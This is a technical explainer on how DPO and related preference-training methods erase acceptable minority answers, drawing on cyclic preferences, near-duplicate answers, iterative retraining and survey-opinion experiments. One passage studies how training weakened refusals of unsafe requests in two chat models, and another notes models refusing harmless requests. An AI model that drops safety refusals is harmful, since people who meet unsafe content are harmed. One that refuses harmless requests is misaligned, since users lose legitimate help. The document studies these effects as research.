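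That answer puts tea first, but it isn't quite the RLHF optimum. The restriction on offsets comes from an approximation that is accurate when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta=1$, the KL-penalised objective with the true scores is highest near $\theta=-1$, where tea would get about 67% instead of 51%.

Gopalan and colleagues report large gains from AuxDPO on language models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gap was smaller when they trained on MMLU-Pro questions directly, with DPO reaching 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when they trained only a small part of the model, as expected if poor fit were the problem. However, these tests have one right answer per question, so they don't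 measure whether other acceptable answers survive. They also compare methods on fixed datasets, and varying the pair counts in a real language model would be a more direct test.

### When the raters don't fit the formula

A more flexible model would fix the drinks example, but it would not fix the problem for preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry assumption. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a model that can represent any probabilities will learn a policy that depends on how often each answer was sampled, unless the preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

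Groups with different tastes are enough to break the assumption, even if each group satisfies it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives the example mentioned earlier, in which changing one answer's share of the sample reverses the ranking of two others. Half the raters belong to group A and half to group B, and their scores, with drinks standing in for the answers, are:

| | Coffee | Tea | Cola |
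|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

In the combined population, tea beats coffee 50.2% of the time. Coffee beats cola 57.5% of the time, and tea beats cola 52.0% of the time. DPO ranks answers by their average win rate against the sampled answers, which voting theory calls the Borda count. The reference model here gives all three drinks the same probability, so it doesn't affect the order. When cola makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two share the rest equally, tea ranks above coffee because of its small lead over coffee. When cola makes up 4%, coffee ranks above tea because its better record against cola outweighs that lead. The order switches when cola makes up about 3.7%.

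Users would hardly notice the flip. At $\beta=0.1$, tea goes from 51% of the coffee-and-tea answers to just under 50%. Larger changes in sampling matter much more. If nearly all the informative comparisons involved cola, tea would fall to about 10% of the coffee-and-tea answers, even though it has the highest average score of the three drinks.

To see whether real opinions are this sensitive, the same paper estimated scores for different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option was sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top choice for 136 of them. In half of the sensitive cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and a shift of 20% changed which answer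 came first. These calculations used survey responses and no language model, but they suggest that the problem is fairly common.

Fixing this requires knowing something about who gave each label, because the paper proves that anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to recover the average scores. In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated groups, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, DPO's ranking agreed with the average score in 67.4% of cases. Using a modified loss and only the labels on which all three groups agreed raised this to 71.7%. Few datasets have labels from every group on every pair. The paper also shows that a direct method of this kind must discard every case where the groups disagree to find the right policy.

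### Near-duplicates as extra votes

Even if every answer is sampled equally often, the result depends on what counts as a separate answer. Suppose the pool in the two-group example contains one text for each drink. At $\beta=0.1$, tea gets about 34% of the coffee-and-tea answers. If we add three rewordings of the cola answer, cola's share of the pool rises from a third to two thirds, and tea's share of the coffee-and-tea answers falls to 19%, even though nobody has changed their mind about either drink. The copies favor coffee because they add comparisons with cola, which coffee beats by a wider margin than tea does.

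Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that the standard way of fitting a reward model has this weakness. Adding a near-copy of an existing answer can change the model's scores substantially, however close the copy is and however many labels there are. With a robust method, a sufficiently close copy would barely change the scores.

Their fix weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In their example, three answers at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer and its copy have a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. The copy gets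 most of that because of its position.

To test this on text, Procaccia and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to describe Paris and to play three types of rater who valued food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original dataset gave romance the highest average score. After they added near-duplicates to the dataset, art scored highest. The weighted version gave roughly the same scores with and without the near-duplicates.

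This result comes from one prompt, with simulated raters and a pool of answers designed to cause the problem, and Procaccia and colleagues say that they don't know how common such duplicates are in practice. The method also needs a good measure of the distance between answers. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and their proof assumes that raters feel similarly about texts with similar embeddings. Two answers that differ by a single "not" could have similar embeddings even though raters feel very differently about them. If the measure works, it helps distinctive answers by giving them more weight than answers that resemble many others, but an answer that nobody sampled still gets no weight.

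### Training on the model's own answers

With a fixed dataset, DPO can also move probability to worse answers outside the recorded pairs, so a falling loss doesn't guarantee a better model (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025, *Preference learning made easy*). Many developers therefore work in rounds, each time sampling candidates from the current model, collecting comparisons and training on them. The model then influences its own pair counts, because the candidates include more of the kinds of answer it already tends to produce.

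Chen and colleagues describe this loop with two settings. The first, $\lambda$, is the share of candidates that come from the current model; the rest come from a fixed source. The second, $\alpha$, determines how far the reference model follows the current one. At $\alpha=0$ developers keep the original reference model throughout, and at $\alpha=1$ they replace it with the latest model each round.

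Most of their analysis concerns identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that scores an answer by its average win rate. In round $t$, let $w_t(y)$ be the average win rate of answer $y$ against that round's candidates. The next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\;e^{w_t(y)/\beta}$$

(The paper uses the letter $\beta$ for the inverse of the quantity meant here.) Suppose 60% of raters prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model starts out even. The gap between the two average win rates is always 0.1, so each round adds 1 to the logarithm of the odds, on top of whatever the reference model carries over. Tea's share of the answers is then:

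| $\alpha$ | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 0.15% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.005% | 0 |

DPO lowers tea's probability faster, to 1.7% after the first round and, with $\alpha=1$, to 0.03% after the second. Replacing the reference model each round removes most of the protection that the KL penalty seemed to offer, because the penalty only keeps each update close to the previous model, and the small changes add up.

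Chen and colleagues prove a general version for preferences with a consistent ranking, in which raters prefer an answer over a lower-ranked rival at least as strongly as over a higher-ranked one. If $\alpha=1$ and some candidates come from the fixed source, the entropy falls to zero and the top answer ends up with all the probability. If $\alpha$ is below 1, every answer keeps some probability, but the top answer's share approaches 100% as $\beta(1-\alpha)$ gets smaller.

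Chen and colleagues present a high $\lambda$ as another cause of collapse, but collapse can happen without it. In the coffee and tea example, $\lambda$ has no effect, and tea disappears at $\alpha=1$ even if every candidate comes from the fixed source. The source of the candidates matters when there are more than two answers. Two excellent answers will both beat a poor one almost every time, so comparisons with poor answers hardly separate them, while comparisons with other excellent answers do. As the model improves, its candidates improve too, and the gap between the best answer and the second best widens. Chen and colleagues prove this for IPO under certain conditions on the preferences. For DPO they prove the weaker result that sampling slightly more evenly, or including slightly more of the lowest-scoring answer, reduces a weighted average of the gaps.

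### Cycles and stability

Preferences don't always form a ranking. Raters might prefer coffee to tea, tea to cola and cola to coffee, as in rock-paper-scissors. If each of these wins has probability $\tfrac12+a$ and both the reference model and the fixed source are even-handed, the balanced policy with a third for each drink is a possible resting point. Chen and colleagues show that IPO moves away from it and keeps oscillating when

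$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1$$

With wins of 70 to 30, $\beta=0.1$ and a fixed reference model, this happens when the current model writes more than about 87% of the candidates. Once coffee becomes common, cola does well because it beats coffee, then tea does well because it beats cola, and so on. A drink that one version of the model rarely suggests may be the usual suggestion a few versions later, so anyone who tested a single version could mistake a temporary drop for a permanent loss.

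For DPO, the second term in the condition is 16 times as large. In the same example, the balanced policy becomes unstable once the current model writes more than about 22% of the candidates. If developers replace the reference model every round, both methods oscillate with any positive $\lambda$.

There is also a condition that guarantees stability for IPO, whatever the preferences and the starting point:

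$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|_2<1$$

Here $P$ is the table of win rates, and the norm measures how far $P$ is from a table in which every comparison is a coin toss. In the 70 to 30 cycle with a fixed reference model, the guarantee holds as long as the current model writes less than about 58% of the candidates. A stronger KL penalty, a more stable reference model or more candidates from other sources would help to satisfy the condition.

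But training can be stable and still nearly eliminate a minority answer. The coffee and tea example with $\alpha=0.9$ meets the condition if the current model writes a tenth of the candidates, yet the model settles at suggesting tea about once in 22,000 replies. A developer might still take it as a good sign that the model stopped changing between rounds.

Chen and colleagues also ran the loop on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They took four answers to each of 7,497 prompts, picked one quality at random for each pair and converted the difference in scores into a win rate. This produced 4,924 consistently ranked sets of preferences and only 118 with cycles, although using a different quality for each pair makes cycles more likely. Raising $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ pushed the entropy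 of the ranked sets close to zero and made the cyclic ones oscillate more on average.

The results come from simulating the update formula for 3,000 rounds, not from training a language model, so they don't show how quickly a real system would lose its variety. They do suggest that collapse will be more common than cycling, because sets of preferences that lead to collapse outnumber those that can cycle by about 40 to 1 in these data.

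## Acceptable answers that always lose or never appear

Measuring the win rates in the previous section takes many labels per pair, but most preference datasets have only one. If the labeler chose A over B, the data contains no evidence that anyone would choose B. This is enough for DPO to push B's probability towards zero, even if B is a good answer.

### One label per pair

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove that no finite margin between chosen and rejected answers minimises the DPO loss if two conditions hold. No answer in the dataset wins one comparison and loses another, and the model has a separate parameter for each answer, so it can set every probability freely. The loss then keeps falling as the margins grow, and it reaches its lowest value only in the limit where every rejected answer has a probability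 of zero. The choice of $\beta$ can slow this process, but the end point is the same for every positive $\beta$.

Suppose A and B are both acceptable and 60% of raters prefer A. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and $\beta=0.1$.

| B's probability | Loss with one label, for A | Average loss with many labels, split 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.7% | 0.511 | 0.673 |
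| 0.0045% | 0.313 | 0.713 |
| 0.0000002% | 0.127 | 0.927 |

With one label, the loss falls with each row and would keep falling indefinitely. With many labels, the loss is lowest when B has 1.7%, the same share the coordinate method had in the earlier geometry example. If B's share drops further, the loss rises because 40% of the labels favour B.

Which answer vanishes depends partly on luck. Four times in ten, the single label would favour B, and A would disappear instead. Three raters would disagree 72% of the time, and any disagreement makes the best margin finite. With two votes for A and one for B, B's best share is 0.1%. Using three raters only helps if the dataset keeps all three votes. If it stores only the majority verdict, B vanishes as before.

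The theorem also guarantees very little for the winning answers, which only have to keep a probability above zero. If A and B both start at 10%, A could fall to one in 100,000 and B to one in $10^{30}$, and the loss would still be only 0.003. Nearly every reply would then be one that no rater had seen.

Fisch and colleagues use a simple model to show what those replies might look like. The model ignores word order and has one adjustable score per word. If "tea with milk" beats "tea with lemon", the words "tea" and "with" cancel out, so training raises the score of "milk" and lowers that of "lemon". After enough training, "milk milk milk" becomes the most likely answer. A real language model takes word order into account and is much harder to break, but a later experiment shows that some real models end up repeating a single token.

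### How closely real training matches the theorem

The condition on wins and losses is easy to meet, because long answers rarely repeat word for word. UltraFeedback has four scored answers for each of 64,000 instructions. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, follow the usual practice of pairing the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the other three. Each answer then appears in at most one pair, so any answer that appears either always wins or always loses.

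A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the assumption of separate parameters is false. If the model can't distinguish the prompts labelled for coffee from those labelled for tea among 1,000 similar drinks prompts, the labels work much like 1,000 labels on one pair, and the votes for tea limit the margin. This limit doesn't apply if the model memorises the label for each prompt. Fisch and colleagues expect such memorisation with typical datasets, since models have far more parameters than there are pairs.

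Real training also stops long before the limit, and how far it gets varies widely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained several models on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. With Pythia-410M, a small model, the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one typically grew by a factor of about 1.9 million. With LLaMA-7B, the factor was about 2.3. These figures are for individual responses. The odds between the classes those responses belong to may have changed less, because a class can lose one wording and keep others.

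### Answers missing from the data

The UltraFeedback recipe leaves two of every four answers out of training. Some of these are probably acceptable, and developers might want the model to give them more often. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that a step of DPO training does not change the probability of an answer left out this way.

The loss contains no term for an answer that is absent from the preference data. The answer's probability can rise or fall, but only as a side effect of changes to other answers, so an excellent absent answer has no advantage over a terrible one. The probabilities of all absent answers can stay fixed only if the total probability of the recorded answers never changes, and in practice it often does.

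According to the paper, an answer that appears in the data gains probability when the model underestimates how often it wins and loses probability when the model overestimates this. An answer that appears once and loses has a win rate of zero in the data, but the Bradley–Terry formula always predicts a win rate above zero. The model therefore always overestimates this answer's win rate, and training keeps lowering its probability.

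The paper also describes the optimum in terms of how often an answer appears on each side of the comparisons. Let $\pi_c(y)$ be its share of the chosen answers and $\pi_r(y)$ its share of the rejected ones. If developers draw the two sides independently, then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a solution method makes up 10% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. At $\beta=0.1$, it becomes about 1,000 times less likely relative to a method equally common in both. For a method that appears in neither, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the formula is undefined.

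DPO's loss comes from an objective whose KL penalty covers all possible answers. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) found in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same loss also comes from an objective whose penalty covers only the recorded answers. Under this second objective, if some unrecorded answer has at least as high a reward as every recorded one, every recorded answer ends up with at most 37% of its reference probability. With only two recorded answers per prompt, a better unrecorded answer almost always exists.

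Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that raises this ceiling from 37% to 100%. In effect, it increases $\beta$ for an answer whose probability has fallen. They report that it reduced the fall in probability on a summarisation dataset and performed about as well as DPO. However, an answer's probability can still fall well below the higher ceiling, and SquaredPO doesn't identify good answers outside the data.

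### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for training that lowers the loss while making the chosen answers less likely. It calls the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

When models were trained on a single prompt with one-token answers, the preferred answer lost probability, sometimes to variants of itself and sometimes to an answer with the opposite meaning. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3% at its lowest point. But the tokens that gained most were the same word with different capitals or a leading space, so affirmative answers as a group lost little. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%,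 and the model became much more likely to reply "Yes".

Their explanation concerns the vectors that a model uses to represent tokens. Training a model to make one answer more likely and another less likely moves it in the direction of the difference between the two answers' vectors. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, including their negative meaning. The remaining direction can match an unrelated or opposite word better than it matches "No".

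For longer answers, they measure similarity with a score called CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\|H_c\|^2$$

$H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors along the chosen and rejected answers. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Training on pairs with low scores made the chosen answers more likely. At higher scores, the chosen answers lost probability, and the loss grew with the score. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

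The theory treats the internal vectors as freely adjustable and the training steps as infinitely small, and neither is true in practice. Still, the score worked in a more serious test, in which Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers per request from each model and labelled a refusal as better than compliance. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the winner. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, because the models already refused most of the time.

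Training on these pairs made the models refuse less. The refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. These figures are for the training prompts, and the held-out prompts showed similar drops. No label preferred compliance to refusal, but in most pairs a perfectly acceptable refusal lost to another refusal. Pushing down the loser made refusals in general less likely. (Safety data can also cause the opposite problem, where a model refuses harmless requests.)

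Razin and colleagues prevented this drop in refusals by removing pairs whose two answers were similar. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, the refusal rate rose. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but when they kept more, the rate fell again. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen answers also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less.

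Discarding 85% or more of the data is wasteful, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) challenges dropping difficult pairs. Its method keeps them and arranges the training as a curriculum, and on UltraFeedback it outperformed several methods that change the loss. Filtering also has a limited purpose, because it mostly keeps pairs in which a refusal beats compliance and so protects the class that the labels favour. If the losing class is also acceptable, as tea is, these clear contrasts make the model less likely to produce it.

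### Why improbable answers fall furthest

Part of the damage comes from how a model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose it suggests coffee 70% of the time, tea 25%, cocoa 4% and cola 1%, and a rater rejects cola. A training step that lowers cola's log-probability reduces cola's score by almost the full step size. It also raises each other drink's score in proportion to its current probability, so coffee's score rises most.

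After one large step, coffee has 79%, tea 18%, cocoa 2.3% and cola 0.2%. Tea and cocoa have lost more than a quarter of their probability, although the rater rejected neither. If the rater had rejected coffee instead, the same step would have made every other drink more likely. Penalising an answer that is already rare favours the most common answer over all others.

Preference training can lower the probability of many answers while raising that of the model's most likely answers. Mouiche and Bahi, following Ren and Sutherland, call this the squeezing effect. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia-410M run, the log-probability of rejected answers fell by 26.4 and that of chosen answers by 11.9. Unrelated answers, which the training had not marked as bad, fell by 27.6, while the model's most likely answers rose by 5.9. An acceptable answer outside the data could therefore lose as much log-probability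 as one that raters had rejected.

They reduce this effect by multiplying the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a gate between 0 and 1:

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.1)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. When $s$ is 20%, the gate is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as usual. At 2%, the gate is about 0.02 and training nearly stops lowering the answer's probability. With this gate, chosen answers in the Pythia run gained 1.2 in log-probability and unrelated answers lost only 1.4.

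With the gate, chosen answers became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset tested, but in some of these plain DPO had caused little or no drop. Under plain DPO, chosen answers lost only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B on Anthropic-HH and gained 1.13 on UltraFeedback. Cal-DPO, another existing loss, also gave a gain of 1.0 on Pythia-410M without a gate. AI judges comparing the finished models' answers preferred the gated versions 52% to 69% of the time, but the test had only 30 prompts.

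### Accurate rankings and broken text

Developers often check preference training by testing whether the model ranks new pairs correctly, but a model can pass this test and still lose the ability to write. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, October 2026) trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four driving decisions, ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. On 600 new lists, the model put the best decision first 99.5% of the time. But 96% of the samples it wrote were degenerate, mostly repeating the meaningless token "textt".

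The training was repeated with 17 base models, and 14 collapsed within six times the usual amount of training. Most settled on a single token, while a couple cycled through forms of a word such as "collision".

A shift in the model's internal vectors caused the collapse. The shift was nearly the same for every prompt and for both chosen and rejected answers. In the runs examined, it lowered the scores of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 nats per token (a fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7). The gap between the scores changed by less than 3 nats, so the shift barely affected the loss. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, but adding random shifts of the same size did not.

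These runs used a training loss that, unlike standard DPO, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and keeps widening the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers until it is very large. Li and colleagues compared this loss on UltraFeedback with DPO and with SimPO, a popular related method that also averages over tokens.

| Training of Llama-2-7B | Gap at which the push nearly stops (nats per token) | Repetitive or nearly empty samples | Reward model prefers trained to original |
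|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, usual budget | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, all parameters, three times the budget | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, three times the budget | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

DPO avoided the collapse because it adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so it needs only a small gap on each token. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss still left 99% of samples degenerate, so the reference model doesn't explain why DPO avoided the collapse. SimPO also did better when it started from a supervised fine-tuned model. That run did not collapse even at three times the budget, although the reward model scored its samples higher than the starting model's only 34% of the time.

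Even with DPO's smaller target, a model can write fluently and still have almost no chance of giving a particular rejected answer. A gap of 0.3 nats per token adds up to about 50 nats over the average answer length of 182 tokens, which makes the preferred answer more than $10^{21}$ times as likely as the rejected one.

In these experiments, across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked new pairs most accurately tended to produce the samples that an outside reward model scored lowest (correlation −0.78). Li and colleagues prevented the collapse in four base models by excluding the shared shift from part of the loss and penalising it directly. Methods that only protect the answers' probabilities were less effective. One such method, from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), is designed to conserve the total probability of each pair, but 78% of the probability lost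 by other tokens still went to a single token.

### Learning from a reward model's scores

Fisch and colleagues' own repair replaces the win-or-lose label with a number. They train a reward model $r$ on the preference data, then train the language model to match the difference between its scores:

$$\left(r(y_1)-r(y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi(y_2)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}\right)^2$$

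A finite difference in scores gives a finite margin. In the 60 to 40 example, a reward model that had learned the true difference of 0.41 would leave B with 1.7% instead of nothing. But a reward model trained on one label per pair can also exaggerate the difference. If it gave A a lead of 5, B's odds at $\beta=0.1$ would be below one in $10^{21}$. The method relies on exaggeration being easier to prevent in reward models than in language models. The probabilities of A and B can also both fall even if the language model matches the difference in their scores. Fisch and colleagues prove that the method reaches the RLHF optimum if the reward model is correct and the training pairs cover all possible answers, which no real dataset does.

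Some versions add a forward KL penalty, which becomes very large if the model stops giving answers that the reference model gives. The version that did best on skewed data also uses five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer answer wins between 20% and 80% of the time.

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with training sets in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of comparisons. A separate reward model, which tended to score longer summaries higher, provided the labels and scored the results. When longer summaries won half the training comparisons or fewer, every version that learned from reward scores beat DPO. On ordinary helpfulness data the advantage was small. The five-model version beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, compared with 64.2% for DPO. The evaluation measured average quality, so the results don't show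 whether the models kept a wider range of good summaries.

### Giving unrecorded answers a place in the loss

Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), the method of Guo and colleagues, deals with absent answers directly. They show that DPO's loss, computed with the true win rates over all possible answers, is equivalent to a sum of two terms:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y)\log\pi(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_\pi(y_1)-r_\pi(y_2))\big)\Big]$$

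Here $s(y)$ is the answer's average win rate minus one half, and $r_\pi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$. The first term raises answers that usually win and lowers those that usually lose. The second term is smallest when the model matches the reference model. It needs no labels, so it could cover every possible answer, but ordinary DPO computes it only for the recorded pairs. The loss therefore doesn't penalize the model when both answers in a pair become less likely.

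PRO restores the missing part with little computation by treating all unrecorded answers as one combined answer, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the recorded answers. In one version, this amounts to adding imaginary comparisons in which every recorded answer ties with the combined answer. These ties limit how far A can rise and how far B can fall. If the second term's weight, $\alpha$, is large enough, an optimum exists with every probability above zero.

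B's probability can still be tiny. Suppose A beats B once, A and B each have a reference probability of 10%, and $\beta=0.1$. If the second term gives half its weight to the unrecorded answers and $\alpha$ is at the lowest value that guarantees an optimum, A ends up with about 96%, B with 0.0025% and all other answers together with 4%. DPO would drive B's probability to zero and would not determine how the rest is split between A and the other answers. PRO fixes the total probability of the unrecorded answers but not how it is divided among them, so an acceptable one can still lose its probability to the others.

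PRO also works with answers individually labelled "desired" or "undesired", so Guo and colleagues could use it to test a severe imbalance. They labelled every chosen answer in Anthropic-HH desired and every rejected one undesired, then discarded 99% of the desired answers, leaving about one for every 100 undesired ones. They trained Pythia-6.9B on this data and used another language model to compare the trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones.

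With the settings that had worked best on the full data, PRO won only 5.6% of comparisons, and KTO, another method for such labels, won 22.6%. Both models produced long runs of repeated and meaningless tokens, and raising $\beta$ by a factor of 10 or 100 did not fix them. Raising $\alpha$ from 2.5 to 17.5 did fix PRO, increasing its win rate to 57.2%, compared with 53.4% on the full data. At $\alpha=10$ PRO won only 35.2%, so the result depends heavily on $\alpha$.

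The opposite imbalance, with 99% of the undesired answers removed, was much less harmful. PRO won 48.9% of comparisons before adjusting $\alpha$ and 50.6% after. At least for these methods, then, a dataset of mostly rejected answers does more harm than one of mostly preferred answers. Many of the "undesired" answers were probably acceptable, since each had only lost to one alternative. The win rate doesn't measure how many of them the repaired model would still give.

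## Survey opinions of two groups mixed in eleven proportions

Opinion surveys record how different groups of people answer questions, many of which have no wrong answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, mixed the answers of two groups in known proportions, trained models on the mixtures and measured which group's answers the models gave.

The questions come from OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center asked in the United States between 2017 and 2021. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high school education, and Evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

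The researchers trained on half of these questions, using 25 rewordings of each, and tested on the original wording of all of them. The questions used in training are called covered, and the rest uncovered. For each pair of groups, the researchers built eleven datasets, in which the share of examples favouring the first group's answer ranges from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

In SFT, the model imitates the favoured answer. In DPO, the two groups' answers form a preference pair, and the mixture determines which one is chosen. The third method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. The model answers each question eight times, and a random draw weighted by the mixture determines which group's answer earns the reward. An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above the average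 for the eight answers.

Liu and colleagues applied five sequences of these methods to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. Every sequence began with SFT. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a 50/50 mixture, so the last stage usually started from a model with no strong overall leaning.

### Scoring agreement and amplification

Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of questions on which the model's most probable option matches the most common answer of group 1 and group 2. If a proportion $p$ of the training examples favour group 1, the agreement score is

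$$\mathrm{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

The amplification score is $\mathrm{Agr}(p)-p$ when $p$ is above 0.5, and $p-\mathrm{Agr}(p)$ when it is below. A positive score means the model's answers are more lopsided than its training data. For example, when Llama was trained with SFT and then DPO on data in which 70% of the examples favoured college graduates, its agreement with graduates on covered questions was 0.97. Its amplification score was therefore 0.27, close to the maximum of 0.30 for that mixture.

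The table averages the scores over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures from 10% to 90%, excluding 50%. The highest possible average is 25 points.

| Training sequence | Covered questions | Range across models and groups | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | +13.2 to +17.3 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | +13.6 to +18.0 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | +1.1 to +15.2 | −7.7 |
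| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | +0.2 to +8.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −5.7 to +17.6 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and sequence had a positive score. The exception was Qwen with the education groups and DPO as the last of three stages. Amplification also persisted when Liu and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, and when they added five times as many general exam questions as opinion examples to the SFT data.

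### Why a faithful model would also score high

These scores count only the most probable option, so they don't show that training exaggerated the probabilities. Suppose a model learns the 70% mixture perfectly and gives the graduates' answer a probability of 70% on every question. That answer is always the most probable, so the agreement score is 1.0 and the amplification score is 0.30, which is worse than the score of any model in the table.

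Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a score that uses all the option probabilities to measure whether the model's distribution of answers is closer to one group's survey responses or the other's. Amplification was lower under all five sequences, with the largest drop under SFT, but was still positive on average. This score has a similar flaw. The perfectly proportional model would get an agreement score of 0.83 on a two-option question where 80% of graduates and 20% of the other group choose the first option, but 1.0 if the groups split 55 to 45 and 45 to 55.

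The confidence measurements are more informative about lost answers. Confidence is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one. After training on the 50 to 50 mixture, average confidence was below 0.25 with SFT alone, about 0.5 with SFT then GRPO, about 0.7 with SFT then DPO, and over 0.9 with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. On a question with two options, a confidence of 0.7 means a probability split of about 95 to 5, and 0.9 means about 99 to 1.

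So the sequence with the least amplification also produced the model least likely to give a second answer. A model can agree with Democrats on half the questions and with Republicans on the other half, yet almost never give the other side's answer to any particular question. SFT alone amplifies strongly by the first score, but when the mixture is nearly even, the model can still give either answer.

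Chance may explain some of DPO's confidence on balanced data. If Liu and colleagues assigned the labels at random, about four in ten questions would have their 25 rewordings split 15 to 10 or more unevenly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds formula gives the less common answer a probability of 1.7% after a 15 to 10 split, even if the model initially gave both answers equal probability.

The sequence that ends in DPO and then GRPO may show low amplification partly because GRPO had little effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO leaves the model so confident that its eight sampled answers rarely differ. In one such run on religion, GRPO never rewarded the Evangelical answer, but the model still agreed with Evangelicals on 15% of the covered questions where it matched either group.

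### Questions the training never covered

On uncovered questions, agreement rose as the mixture went from about 30% to 70% and changed little outside that range. Most average amplification scores were negative because the models' answers were less lopsided than the data. The only positive averages were for OLMo on party questions, after SFT alone and after SFT followed by DPO. The shift was weakest for education, where the scores ranged from −9.1 to −21.9.

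If training taught a general political or religious outlook, we would expect some shift on questions the training data didn't cover. But the models may also have learned to prefer certain option numbers. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, a higher share of one group's answers in the training data usually made the models agree with that group less. This would happen if a model had learned to answer "2" to a question rather than learning the opinion labeled 2. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect of the mixture, especially after DPO or GRPO.

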